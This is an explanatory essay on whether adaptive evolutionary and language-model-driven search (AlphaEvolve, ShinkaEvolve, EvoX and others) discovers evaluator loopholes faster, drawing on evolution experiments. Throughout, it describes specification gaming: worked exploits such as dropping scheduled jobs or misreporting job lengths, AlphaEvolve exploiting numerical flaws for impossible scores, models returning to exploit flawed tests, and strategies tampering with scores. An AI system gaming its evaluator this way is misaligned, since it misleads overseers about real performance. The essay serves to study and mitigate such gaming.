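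Case and Lehre (2020), in *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure*, removed the need to supply suitable rates in advance. In their method, each offspring's rate is its parent's rate raised or lowered by a fixed factor, so rates can take many values. They tested it on a version of LeadingOnes that counts only the first k of n bits, without providing k to the search. Self-adaptation takes time proportional to at most k², compared with nk for a simple search at the usual fixed rate of one flip per copy. If 100 of 10,000 bits count, the difference is a hundredfold, ignoring constant factors.

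### What this means for loopholes

The sphere calculation applies to whatever the evaluator ranks highest. Suppose the center of the sphere is an exploit, such as a combination of settings that makes a physics simulator miscalculate energy, and the score rises smoothly toward it. If the exploit works only within a thousandth of the starting distance from the center, the adaptive search still reaches it in about 580 generations, while the best fixed step size needs about 21,400. Adaptation would speed up gaming here, but it would speed up the search for an intended solution just as much if the score rose toward that solution in a similar way.

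The size of the exploit's score advantage makes little difference to the methods Auger and Hansen study, which use scores only to compare candidates. Log-normal self-adaptation and CMA-ES both work this way, so they behave identically if the evaluator squares all its positive scores or changes them in any other way that preserves their order. In the scheduling example, choosing parents with equal probability from the top five programs would cut the job-dropping program's share of the next offspring from about two thirds to one fifth.

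Ranking only slows the takeover, however. With 100 parents and 200 offspring, each parent has two offspring on average. If a single program finds an exploit and its descendants always inherit it, they could fill all 100 parent places in about seven generations. Ranking also gives small loopholes more influence than the points they gain would suggest, because a program that cheats its way to first place gets the same rank whether it leads by 0.01 points or by 44.

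Ranking also does not protect against luck. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) re-evaluated three finalists from one CMA-ES run and three from one random search. All the CMA-ES finalists scored lower than before, while the random-search finalists scored higher.

#### A distant false peak

Adaptation can have the opposite effect on a distant loophole. Suppose an evaluator for a two-variable sphere function mistakenly gives the top score to every point in a disc of radius r = 0.1 that lies d = 10 units from the true optimum. The score does not rise toward the disc, so the search can find it only by landing in it.

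If the parent is already close to the true optimum, the chance that a mutation lands in the disc is about

(r²/2σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²)

Shrinking the step size reduces this chance dramatically:

| Step size | Chance per candidate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 1.25 | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |

A search with a fixed step size of 5 has a 93% chance of hitting the disc within 100,000 candidates. Suppose an adaptive search starts at the same step size and halves it every 1,000 candidates as it closes in on the true optimum. It is better at finding that optimum, but its chance of hitting the disc is only about 2.7%, nearly all of it from the first 1,000 candidates.

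That comparison depends on the starting step size. If the designers had fixed it at 1.25, the non-adaptive search would almost never find the disc, while an adaptive one might find it after enlarging its steps. On a steady slope, larger steps keep yielding larger gains, and Kumar and colleagues found that both self-adaptation and the one-fifth rule could keep increasing the step size there. A long stretch of legitimate improvement could therefore bring a distant loophole within reach. With many variables, though, random steps of any size would practically never hit such a small isolated region, so the comparison matters most for loopholes that depend on only a few variables.

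Hansen points out that step-size control does not stop a search from ending in a local optimum. This can help avoid specification gaming if the local optimum is a legitimate solution and an exploit elsewhere scores higher. But a search that starts near a minor loophole could settle there and miss a legitimate solution that scores higher.

#### Loopholes beyond a local peak

Dang and Lehre's theorem implies the opposite if the all-zeros string is an honest program and the all-ones string is an exploit. Their self-adaptive search would then find the exploit exponentially faster than the fixed-rate searches covered by their theorems.

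The main difference from the disc is that the score rises again beyond the peak, because every additional leading 1 earns a point. Candidates that leave the honest solution can improve step by step until they overtake it, provided the search accepts worse candidates for a while. So the theory predicts faster discovery of a loophole when it gives partial credit and the search accepts temporarily worse candidates, but slower discovery when the loophole is isolated and the search is converging on an honest optimum.

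Case and Lehre's result suggests another risk. An evaluator that counts only the first k bits resembles a test suite that leaves most of a program untested. Changes to the uncounted bits do not lower the score, so mutation rates can rise until they suit the counted bits. If the true objective also depends on the uncounted bits, a higher rate will damage them faster. The score would still be correct for the bits it covers, and the harm would come from incomplete coverage rather than a specific exploit.

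### Why mutation rates can decay

Self-adaptation often drives mutation rates toward zero, and the search stops at a poor solution. This happens because most mutations are harmful, so offspring that barely differ from their parent do better in the next generation. Kumar and colleagues cite Glickman and Sycara (2000) and Rudolph (2001) on this problem, which would also affect the search for loopholes.

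*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Clune and colleagues first did 50 runs at each of 15 fixed mutation rates. After about 15,000 generations, the best rate was about 4.6 mutations per program per generation.

When the rate was then allowed to evolve, populations that started at 0.001 ended with rates more than two orders of magnitude below the best fixed rate. In populations that started at 10, the rate fell past the best fixed rate and kept falling. Final fitness, on a logarithmic scale, was 14.45 at the best fixed rate, 4.61 in populations that started at 10, and 1.23 in those that started at 0.001.

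To find out why, Clune and colleagues had programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. In all 50 runs, the non-mutating programs replaced the mutating ones in fewer than 40 generations. At 4.6 mutations per copy, only about 1% of offspring would be exact copies, so the mutating programs were at a large disadvantage before a useful mutation could appear in any of them.

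How close evolved mutation rates came to the best fixed rate depended on the shape of the problem. They came close in a simpler environment, where the score had no valley or only a narrow one between its peaks. Wider valleys required more mutation, but lower rates evolved. When a population needed several harmful changes before a gain, it usually lost its high-mutation members before reaching that gain.

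This suggests that self-adaptation can delay exploits that lie across a valley, and would delay legitimate breakthroughs there for the same reason. A similar delay occurs in the two-type model.

One of the competitions used a wide valley and compared the best mutation rate for that environment with a rate one quarter as high. The lower rate took over in 24 of 250 runs when every program started on the lower peak, but never when a single program with the higher rate started on the far side of the valley. This suggests that if the far side were an exploit, selection would favor whichever mutation rate had reached it, at least while the exploit was spreading.

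### Judging a mutation rate by its best result

Kumar and colleagues propose a remedy called group elite selection. The search divides its offspring into groups and gives each group its own mutation rate (here, the step size). It judges each rate by the best change in its group rather than the average. The search keeps the best rate unchanged and creates the others by randomly adjusting the most successful rates.

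Their explanation starts with very small mutations on a smooth slope. About half improve the score and half worsen it, so the average change is zero whatever the step size. Larger mutations on a rugged problem usually do harm, so under a rule based on the average change, the best choice is often not to mutate. However, the best change in a group of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, and this gain grows in proportion to the step size as long as the steps stay small. Under a rule based on the best change, the best step size is therefore greater than zero wherever the score still has a slope.

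In tests with five runs per setting, group elite selection beat the other practical methods on almost all of the standard functions. Its step sizes stayed close to those found by a method that looks 100 generations ahead and takes much more computation. Performance dropped when Kumar and colleagues replaced the best change with the average. But the one-fifth rule did better on image classification, and group elite selection failed on a control task where rewards were very rare. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it had no useful signal for choosing between rates on that task.

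This remedy would probably make distant loopholes easier to find on rugged problems, because the search keeps taking steps large enough to cross valleys. Its credit rule also resembles the best-in-batch rule discussed earlier, because one exploit is enough to rank its group's rate first, even if every other offspring in the group is worse than its parent.

Self-adaptation might not help much with the isolated disc. Near the true optimum, a group with large steps would almost always produce only worse candidates, while a group with small steps could still find slight improvements. The search would favor small steps until a large one happened to hit the disc.

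Even after a large step finds an exploit, selection might not favor large steps for long. Group elite selection ranks the step sizes, so a huge gain counts no more than one that narrowly beats the other groups. Once the exploit becomes a parent, its offspring count as improvements only if they score even higher, and large steps would rarely achieve that on a narrow peak. The search might then return to small steps and refine the exploit for the rest of the run.

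## Do populations that evolve to adapt quickly also find loopholes quickly?

A step size controls how far a mutation moves a candidate, but the same mutation procedure can still give two candidates with equal scores very different offspring. Suppose two scheduling programs produce the same schedule, one by sorting the jobs by length before assigning them and the other by following a handwritten list of which job goes where. Changing one word in the sorting program can reverse the order for every workload, while changing one entry in the list moves a single job.

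Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, define evolvability as a genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. It depends heavily on the genotype-phenotype map, which is the relationship between genes and the traits they produce. They give two examples from early attempts to evolve computer programs. Friedberg (1959) mutated program code directly and failed, because mutations practically randomized what the programs did. Koza (1992) succeeded on complex tasks by exchanging whole branches of the programs' structure.

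Selection can also change how genotypes map to phenotypes, so a search can come to behave as if its variation operator had been optimized, even if its mutation procedure never changes. Researchers have studied this in simulated circuits, digital organisms and bacteria. Their experiments measured how quickly populations reached new goals. None used a deliberately flawed evaluator or counted exploits, so the results bear on specification gaming only if a newly opened loophole acts like a new goal.

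### How selection can prepare for future demands

Selection can favor lineages whose variation suits recurring demands, even though it has no foresight. Wagner and Altenberg describe one way this can happen, in which a gene that raises the chance of helpful mutations elsewhere in the genome hitchhikes with them, much as step sizes do in self-adaptation. Sexual reproduction weakens this effect because it separates the gene from the mutations it helped produce. An outer loop that records which operator produced each gain avoids this problem.

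Andreas Wagner (2022) noted that there was still little experimental evidence that selection could favor evolvability. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, then tested the idea for three years with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One type of this bacterium makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of its liquid, and another type does not. They ran four groups of eight lineages, and each lineage had to evolve repeatedly from one type to the other and back. If a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

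In one group, which went through 80 switches, mutations gradually became concentrated in one regulatory gene. A copying error could duplicate a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of this gene. The extra copy disabled the gene and turned on cellulose production, and losing it reversed both effects. Repeated sequences make further copying errors more likely, so each duplication made the next switch easier. Bacteria that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as those with any other mutation. With six copies of the sequence, this kind of mutation occurred in the gene more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. The mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not rise.

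As these duplications became common, the share of lineages that died out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. If the switches were independent, about 35% of lineages would survive ten in a row at the 10% rate, compared with 5% at the 26% rate.

Of the other three groups, two evolved mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher across the whole genome, and one died out. A targeted mechanism evolved in only one of the four groups, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their regime was contrived and that such strict selection between lineages is probably rare in nature.

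A follow-up experiment showed that a lineage can make one switch without being ready for the next. The researchers started 32 lineages from bacteria with one extra copy of the sequence, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only a day for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died out at the next switch. The lineages that survived had made the first switch by gaining three more copies. Both mutations met the first day's requirement equally well, but only the added copies made the next switch easy enough for a lineage to survive it.

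### Goals that share parts

The bacteria kept returning to the same two states. A harder test is whether populations can adapt quickly to goals they have never encountered.

In *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), Kashtan, Noor and Alon evolved simulated genomes toward goals that changed repeatedly but kept the same subgoals. A news release from their institute, *Computer simulation shows how evolution may have speeded up* (2007), gives the example of replacing an "or" in the goal with an "and". These populations reached their goals in fewer generations than populations evolving toward a constant goal, and the speed-up was greater for harder goals.

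In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) then tested new goals. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, w, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. One goal was to output 1 if x and y differ or if w and z differ. Every 20 generations, they switched to a related goal, such as outputting 1 if x and y are equal or if w and z differ. A circuit that perfectly meets one of these two goals gives the wrong output for 8 of the 16 possible input combinations under the other.

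After a few thousand generations, the populations could often recover from a switch within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a constant goal needed about twelve times as many generations. The circuits that had evolved under changing goals had a separate module for each comparison, and a few positions in the genome could change a module from "differ" to "equal". Such circuits rarely evolve under a constant goal because, according to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better.

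To test the circuits on unfamiliar goals, Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of genomes with varied and constant histories and recorded whose descendants took over:

| New goal | Runs won by genomes with a varied history |
|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | About 75% |
| One unfamiliar part | About 70% |
| Randomly chosen function | About half |

In another experiment, RNA molecules evolved toward target shapes. Genomes with a varied history won 68% of the runs when the target combined familiar parts in a new way, but had no significant advantage when one part was unfamiliar. So a varied history helped when new goals resembled old ones, but how similar they had to be depended on the system.

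The more evolvable circuits also used more gates than necessary. When the goal stopped changing, they lost their evolvability within a few tens of generations if smaller circuits had even a slight advantage. If a search's evaluator stays the same for a long time, the search could lose its ability to adapt quickly in the same way, unless the operator is a prompt or program that the loop stores separately and does not prune.

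### Evolution can overfit its past

Even when goals share parts, a population may learn only the goals it has encountered. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, compare this to overfitting in machine learning. They simulated a network of genes that regulate one another and produce a pattern, drawn as an insect with or without features such as wings and antennae. Eight target insects combined the same features in different ways. The researchers evolved the network on three of them in turn, then checked which insects it tended to produce from random starting points.

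The result depended on how often the target changed over 24 million generations. When it changed every 2 generations, the network produced a single compromise insect that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and three new combinations, but the old targets still dominated. At a similar rate of change, the network's fit to the old targets kept improving, while its fit to the five unseen targets improved at first and then got worse.

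Kouvaris and colleagues tried three remedies based on standard machine-learning methods. Adding random noise to the targets helped a little, and so did a penalty on strong connections between genes. A penalty that favored fewer connections worked best, and with it the network produced all eight insects. The three examples contained accidental patterns, such as two features that happened to appear together, and this penalty removed the weak connections that stored them. When the penalty was too large, the network learned nothing.

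They also froze the connections and measured how quickly the networks adapted to each target, which resembles the transfer test for an optimized operator. Networks that had evolved with noise or a penalty adapted faster than the others. The simulation followed a single genome and accepted only mutations with an immediate benefit, so the experiment also shows that evolvability can arise without the competition between lineages that Barnett and colleagues imposed.

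If the same holds for exploits, an overfitted operator would mostly propose exploits that the designers have already patched, while one that generalizes would recombine parts of those exploits into new ones. Measures that help an operator generalize, such as keeping its prompt short, might then make it better at finding both legitimate solutions and loopholes.

### Patching as a changing environment

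*Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post about the circuit experiments, describes varying the goals as changing the reward function every so often. Designers do something similar when they repeatedly patch an evaluator. But a new goal lowers the score of every circuit that fitted the old one, whereas a patch should lower only the scores of exploits, so it should not penalize an operator for having produced honest candidates.

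*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria, 2019) comes closer to this situation because one reward stayed constant while another came and went. The experiment used Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which Clune and colleagues studied mutation rates. Programs that performed a logical task called XOR always ran 8 times as fast. A harder task, EQU, made them run 32 times as fast, but in two of the three treatments this reward was available for only half of each cycle of about 30 generations. During the other half, performing EQU earned nothing in the benign treatment and made programs run 32 times slower in the harsh one. Each treatment had 50 populations.

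We can think of XOR as the intended behavior and EQU as an exploit that is rewarded more while the loophole is open. The benign treatment then resembles a patch that stops rewarding the exploit, and the harsh treatment resembles a patch that penalizes any candidate that uses it.

After about 6,000 generations, programs from both changing environments could lose EQU through a single mutation, and regain it through another, more easily than programs from the constant environment. Many still carried inactive remnants of the code that had performed EQU, which may have helped them regain it. By analogy, if a patch removes an exploit and a later version of the evaluator reopens the loophole, the search might recover the exploit quickly. Beigi and colleagues found such a recovery with real loopholes, when their model returned to exploiting flawed tests much faster than it had first learned to exploit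 them.

Canino-Koning and colleagues then offered small rewards for 75 new tasks. While the cycles continued, the harsh populations discovered fewer of these tasks than the benign ones and performed far fewer at any one time, probably because the large rewards and penalties for EQU outweighed the small rewards for anything new. When the harsh cycles stopped, these populations discovered about as many new tasks as the populations with a constant history. The benign populations did not perform significantly more new tasks than the constant ones either. So populations that had become very good at regaining a familiar task were no better at learning new ones.

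However, the harsh populations had come across a median of 28 of the new tasks before those tasks were rewarded, compared with 22 in the other treatments. Canino-Koning and colleagues suggest that repeated population crashes put the harsh populations through more mutations. Heavy penalties for a known exploit might likewise push a search into more unusual behavior, some of which could become exploits if the evaluator later rewarded it.

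### When the next loophole resembles the last

Whether experience speeds up gaming therefore depends largely on how much new loopholes have in common with old ones. In the scheduling example, suppose the designers add a check for missing jobs. A program could then list all six jobs but start them all at the same moment. The last job would finish after 10 hours, and if the evaluator does not check for overlaps, the program would score 10, well above the legitimate maximum of 6.67. If the designers add a check for overlaps, another program could report that every job takes one minute.

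All three exploits work because the evaluator accepts the program's description of the schedule without checking it. An operator that has learned to alter this description could find the next such loophole quickly. But this would not help it find an unrelated flaw any faster, such as an evaluator that awards a high score by default when it crashes.

Whether an adapted operator speeds up the search depends on how often new loopholes resemble earlier ones. Suppose a fixed operator needs 20,000 proposals on average to exploit whichever loophole is open, the same wait as in the two-type model. Suppose also that an adapted operator needs 2,000 if the loophole resembles an earlier one, but 40,000 if it doesn't, because it now proposes unfamiliar ideas less often.

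| Share of new loopholes that resemble earlier ones | Average wait with the adapted operator |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40,000 proposals |
| 20% | 32,400 |
| 50% | 21,000 |
| 80% | 9,600 |
| 100% | 2,000 |

With these numbers, the adapted operator is faster on average once about 53% of new loopholes resemble earlier ones. The penalty for unfamiliar loopholes is an assumption, although Parter and colleagues found that genomes with a varied history adapted to random goals at least as slowly as the others. Without the penalty, any resemblance would shorten the average wait.

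The average wait can also be misleading for short runs. If only 20% of new loopholes resemble earlier ones, the adapted operator takes longer on average to find an exploit than the fixed operator does. But it has a 17% chance of finding one within 2,000 proposals, compared with 10% for the fixed operator, because it finds familiar loopholes early and takes much longer to find the others.

The evolution experiments don't show how similar real loopholes are. Language models that learn to game one kind of task sometimes game other kinds too, which suggests that some loopholes are similar enough for learning to exploit one to help with another. The order in which loopholes are patched could also matter. Designers will often find and close the easiest ones first, which leaves the search with gradually harder ones. In *Guided evolution of in silico microbial populations in complex environments*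 (Mozhayskiy and Tagkopoulos, 2012), simulated microbes evolved faster when they passed through increasingly complex environments. A series of patches might train an operator in a similar way, provided each new loophole builds on the last.

How closely new loopholes resemble old ones also depends on how the designers patch them. If they add separate checks for missing jobs, overlaps and false job lengths, the operator can still exploit any other errors in the description in the same way. If the evaluator instead ran the jobs and timed them, it would close all of these loopholes at once. Any that remained would probably be of a different kind, so what the operator had learned from earlier exploits would help little.

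## What happens when prompts and search rules evolve along with the candidates?

The circuits and bacteria stored their past successes in their genes. A search that uses a language model can also store past successes in words, as advice, example programs or rules for choosing what to change next. This makes useful ideas easier to pass on, and it may make loopholes easier to pass on too.

### How a language model acts as a mutation operator

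AlphaEvolve builds a new prompt for every mutation. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop, which repeats these steps:

1. The program database supplies a parent program and several other programs as inspiration.
2. The system writes a prompt that contains these programs, usually with their scores, and instructions for proposing changes.
3. A language model returns an edit as pairs of code blocks, one to find in the parent and one to put in its place.
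4. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator scores the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and later prompts can include it.

In the scheduling example, a prompt might contain the longest-first program, which scored 6.25, and an older program that scored 5.6. The model could work out that sorting the jobs helped. Once the job-dropping program, which scored 50, is in the database, it can appear in a prompt too, and the model could copy its trick into other programs. This can happen even if the designers never change the model, the instructions or the rules for building prompts. A fixed language-model operator can therefore repeat exploits more easily than a fixed random mutation can, which should narrow the gap between fixed and adaptive search.

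Besides the instructions and search rules, an outer loop can optimize which examples go into the prompt and which of several models to use. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, AlphaEvolve's evaluators can also return written feedback, which the system appends to later prompts. The feedback helps the model avoid repeating errors, but it also reveals which errors the evaluator checks for. If it often mentions duplicated jobs and never mentions missing ones, a capable model might guess that the evaluator doesn't check for missing jobs.

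### The operator's pull before selection

Language models tend to produce some programs much more readily than others. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this tendency by removing selection. They had a model mutate a small program that steers an agent around a grid, then keep mutating the result, for 300 steps in total. They accepted every valid mutation, whether or not it improved the program.

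Classical random mutation visited about 270 different programs and 143 different "skeletons" per chain. Two programs have different skeletons if they still differ after ignoring details such as which direction the agent turns. The median chain from the language model visited only about 10 skeletons, and some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many programs and skeletons the model visited. With the instruction "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", it visited an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons over 30 runs. With "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", the averages were 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. Prompts that looked similar could also produce very different results. In a smaller comparison of seven models, with only one run for each model and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few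 as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons.

This pull could make some exploits appear very early and keep others from appearing at all, depending on whether they resemble the programs the model tends to write. The two instructions differ about 80-fold in the number of skeletons they reach, so an outer loop that finds the more exploratory wording might expose loopholes the original prompt would have missed. But it might settle on the narrower wording if small edits earn more reliable gains. Gurkan and colleagues used one very simple programming language and compared only the programs' code, not their behavior. They leave open how selection would change the result.

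A system can vary its prompts without using scores to choose them. Google Cloud explains that AlphaEvolve automatically varies its core instructions from one generation to the next to avoid repetitive code. This variation could widen the search for loopholes, but it would not favor the instructions that had led to exploits.

### Where a search can store what worked

Promptbreeder, which Fernando, Banarse and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system that did learn from scores. It evolves task prompts, which are instructions for solving a set of problems, together with mutation prompts, which are instructions for rewriting the task prompts. The language model can also rewrite the mutation prompts. A mutation prompt has no score of its own and survives when the task prompts it belongs with score well, much as a step size survives with its candidate in self-adaptation. An instruction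 such as "make the answer look like the examples the grader accepted" could spread this way.

AlphaEvolve has a similar option. A language model suggests instructions and context for the main prompt, and these suggestions evolve in a separate database from the programs. If designers patch a loophole and delete the programs that used it, they might therefore leave behind instructions that helped produce those programs.

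ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, adapts in two other ways. First, it chooses among several language models, shifting its requests toward those whose edits have received the most credit. It does this with a version of UCB1, a standard algorithm for dividing attempts among options with unknown payoffs, which tracks each option's average payoff and adds a bonus for options it has tried less often. Second, it keeps a "meta-scratchpad", for which a language model periodically reviews recent programs, summarizes what the successful ones have in common and adds recommendations to the mutation prompt (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*). In the paper's main experiment, it did this every ten generations.

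Shifting requests toward one model can favor exploits only if that model is more prone to them. The scratchpad, by contrast, could turn the job-dropping program into a recommendation to schedule fewer jobs, which would then reach prompts that don't include the program. The reviewing model might instead recognize the missing jobs as an error and advise against dropping them. Lange and colleagues did not test how the scratchpad affects exploits.

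A more recent system, *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), keeps a written description of the strategy behind each program and groups similar strategies together. Every ten generations, a language model lists which groups are working, which have stopped improving and which deserve more attention. As inspiration for new programs, SEAEVO gives the model only the descriptions and scores of existing ones, without their code. A description such as "leave out long jobs to finish sooner", with a score of 50 beside it, would be easy for a model to apply to a new program and for a human auditor to notice.

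### How EvoX replaces its strategy

In EvoX, the outer loop changes the search strategy, which is a piece of code that chooses the parents, the examples and one of three kinds of edit. The process has four main steps:

1. EvoX uses one strategy for a window of W evaluations, which Liu and colleagues set to 10% of the total budget.
2. It compares the best score in the database before the window, s_start, with the best score after it, s_end. It then records the strategy's credit: J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W.
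3. If the gain is at least as large as a set threshold, EvoX keeps the strategy for another window.
4. If the gain is smaller, a language model writes a new strategy, usually by modifying one with high credit. Its prompt includes earlier strategies and statistics about the current programs.

Changing the strategy never resets the population, so any exploit stays in the database.

The logarithm gives more credit for gains that start from a higher score, because Liu and colleagues expect these to be harder to achieve, but it does not fully correct for timing. In their circle-packing run, random sampling came first and raised the score by 0.59 from 0.364, while a later strategy added only 0.004. Applied to these whole phases, the formula gives random sampling about 46 times as much credit as the later strategy, mostly because random sampling ran when improvement was easy.

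The same problem affects exploits. The strategy running when an exploit appears gets the credit, even if another strategy would have produced the exploit just as quickly. Copying the credited strategy speeds up gaming only if that strategy made the exploit more likely.

A strategy's code can read the scores, so it might also raise its credit by tampering with them. In the prompt for writing strategies, Liu and colleagues instruct the model not to modify any program's scores.

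### One honest gain and one exploit

ShinkaEvolve gives each edit a credit of exp(max(gain, 0)) − 1. The gain is the new program's score minus its parent's score or the initial program's score, whichever is higher. Lange and colleagues chose the exponential to favor "bold, high-risk, high-reward mutations" over safer small improvements.

We can apply both formulas to the scheduling example, where the honest edit raises the score from 5.56 to 6.25 and the exploit raises it from 6.25 to 50. For EvoX, suppose each is the only improvement in its own window of ten evaluations.

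| Credit rule | Honest edit | Exploit | Exploit credit divided by honest credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain itself | 0.69 | 43.75 | 63 |
| EvoX | 0.41 | 27.4 | 66 |
| ShinkaEvolve, before normalization | 1.0 | 10,000,000,000,000,000,000 | 10 quintillion |

Neither formula accounts for how the program achieved its gain. EvoX's credit is almost proportional to the gain, so it favors the exploit about as strongly as the raw scores do. ShinkaEvolve's rule is convex, and extremely convex for large gains.

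The size of this effect depends on the units of the score. If the evaluator divided 1 rather than 100 by the finish time, the two gains would be about 0.007 and 0.44. ShinkaEvolve would then favor the exploit by a factor of only 79, and EvoX by 71. Many scores in these papers are around 1 or smaller, so the exponential has little effect on most gains.

ShinkaEvolve normalizes its credits using statistics from earlier credits, so that the units of the score matter less. But if this only divides every credit by the same number, the ratio of the exploit's credit to the honest edit's credit stays the same.

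Even an enormous credit may not change the choice of model much. Suppose the loop has made 100 proposals spread evenly over five models, scales its credits so that the largest is 1, and uses the standard UCB1 bonus. After one exploit, the model that produced it would get only about three extra proposals before the others got another turn. The scaling would do more harm by shrinking the honest credits to nearly zero, so the loop could no longer use them to identify which models were good at honest work.

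### What happens after the first exploit

EvoX measures gains against the best score in the whole database. Once an exploit has raised that score to 50, a strategy gets no credit for repeating the exploit or for improving an honest program from 6.25 to 6.67. Only a program that scores above 50 counts, and each point above 50 counts about twice as much as a point gained from 6.25, because of the logarithmic weighting of the starting score. A strategy that keeps producing good honest programs would look stagnant, and EvoX would replace it.

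The new strategy would probably be a modified version of the one running when the exploit appeared. Liu and colleagues bias the choice of which strategy to modify toward those with high credit. If the choice were proportional to credit, and the history held four honest windows with a credit of 0.41 each, EvoX would pick the exploit's strategy 94% of the time.

ShinkaEvolve would behave differently because it compares each program with its own parent. Honest edits to honest parents still count as gains, although their credits may be tiny after normalization. But a model also earns full credit for the exploit each time it drops jobs from another honest program, whereas EvoX rewards only exploits that score higher than the last.

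ShinkaEvolve's usual rule for choosing parents limits how quickly an exploit spreads. Each program's weight depends on how far its score is above or below the median, but the effect levels off, so no program can get more than twice the median program's weight. A program's weight also falls as it produces offspring. If four honest programs each score 6.25, one exploit scores 50, and all have the same number of offspring, the exploit would be the next parent one third of the time, compared with about two thirds under the score-proportional rule used earlier. However, the best programs also appear in prompts as examples, so an exploit can influence edits to other parents.

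### Evidence that evolving the strategy raises scores

EvoX's clearest result comes from a signal-processing task, where programs filter noise out of a changing series of measurements. EvoX's final score was 34.1% higher than that of a static baseline, which also had 100 iterations. Both started by choosing parents and examples at random, and the baseline kept that rule throughout. The biggest gain came at about iteration 48, after EvoX had begun to pair programs that were good at different parts of the task.

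The 34.1% figure comes from a run with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The advantage with GPT-5 is less certain, because Liu and colleagues report EvoX's average score on this task as 0.71 in one table and 0.66 in another, which is either 30% or 20% above random sampling.

They also tested EvoX on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. They ran four fixed strategies, then started EvoX from each one. Scores under the fixed strategies soon stopped improving, while EvoX reached higher scores from every starting point. With GPT-5, EvoX needed less than $1 of model calls to pass a score of 0.031, compared with $7.60 for ShinkaEvolve and $15.40 for OpenEvolve.

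EvoX had a better average score than random sampling in 26 of 28 comparisons, which covered eight mathematical and six systems tasks, each with two models. Random sampling did better on a database task with Gemini and on a cloud-transfer task with GPT-5. Each average covers only three runs. The comparisons matched the number of candidates, but EvoX used additional model calls to write its strategies.

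Other adaptive designs improved scores too. SEAEVO raised them by an average of 20.6% on four systems tasks. ShinkaEvolve did better on circle packing when it adapted its choice of model than when it used a fixed, even mix of models. Lange and colleagues call this improvement slight in one place and significant in another.

All these numbers are scores from the evaluators that guided the searches, so we can't tell from them how much of each gain would hold up in an audit or a held-out test. The risk of specification gaming varies between tasks. An evaluator can calculate the areas of triangles directly from the coordinates of the points, but the signal-processing score combines four measures and might reward an unintended balance between them.

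The effect of a loophole can be measured in circle packing, where the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The evaluator in ShinkaEvolve's main run allowed errors of up to one millionth, so circles could overlap very slightly. Lange and colleagues found that shrinking every radius by 0.00000001 made the winning arrangement exactly valid. This lowered its score only from 2.6359831 to 2.6359828, so the loophole had contributed almost nothing. When they repeated the search with an exact evaluator, the search needed more candidates to reach a similar score. A slightly lenient evaluator can therefore help a search find good solutions with fewer candidates, provided that someone corrects the result afterward.

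### AlphaEvolve and weak verifiers

AlphaEvolve has produced more serious exploits. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied it to 67 mathematical problems and described a "cheating phenomenon" in which it sometimes exploited flaws in their setup instead of finding genuine solutions.

The most detailed case was the first problem they tried. The goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. Mathematicians had proved that the true value cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. AlphaEvolve "always eventually figured out a way to cheat" with a highly irregular function that earned an impossibly high score.

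For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by checking its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function sin²(10πx) is zero at all of these points, so the estimate is zero, but the true area is 0.5. When a score divides by an area, an underestimate like this can make the score far too high.

Georgiev and colleagues now recommend step functions with fixed step widths and bounded heights for this problem. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several related problems. The restriction excludes the irregular functions that the evaluator had scored incorrectly, so it works whether or not the operator has learned to propose them.

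They also mention evaluators that tested whether a function was positive by checking only selected points. The function (x − 0.05)² − 0.001, for example, is positive at every multiple of 0.1 but negative at 0.05. Other exploits took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models. They do not report how many runs cheated or how long it took.

For most of the later problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for mathematical objects, instead of proposing the objects directly. Each program runs for a fixed amount of time and gets the score of the best object it finds. A single language model call can then lead to millions of attempts against the evaluator. This makes legitimate search much more efficient, but it also gives each call far more chances to hit a numerical flaw. Comparing exploit rates would therefore require matching the number of objects tested as well as the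 number of model calls.

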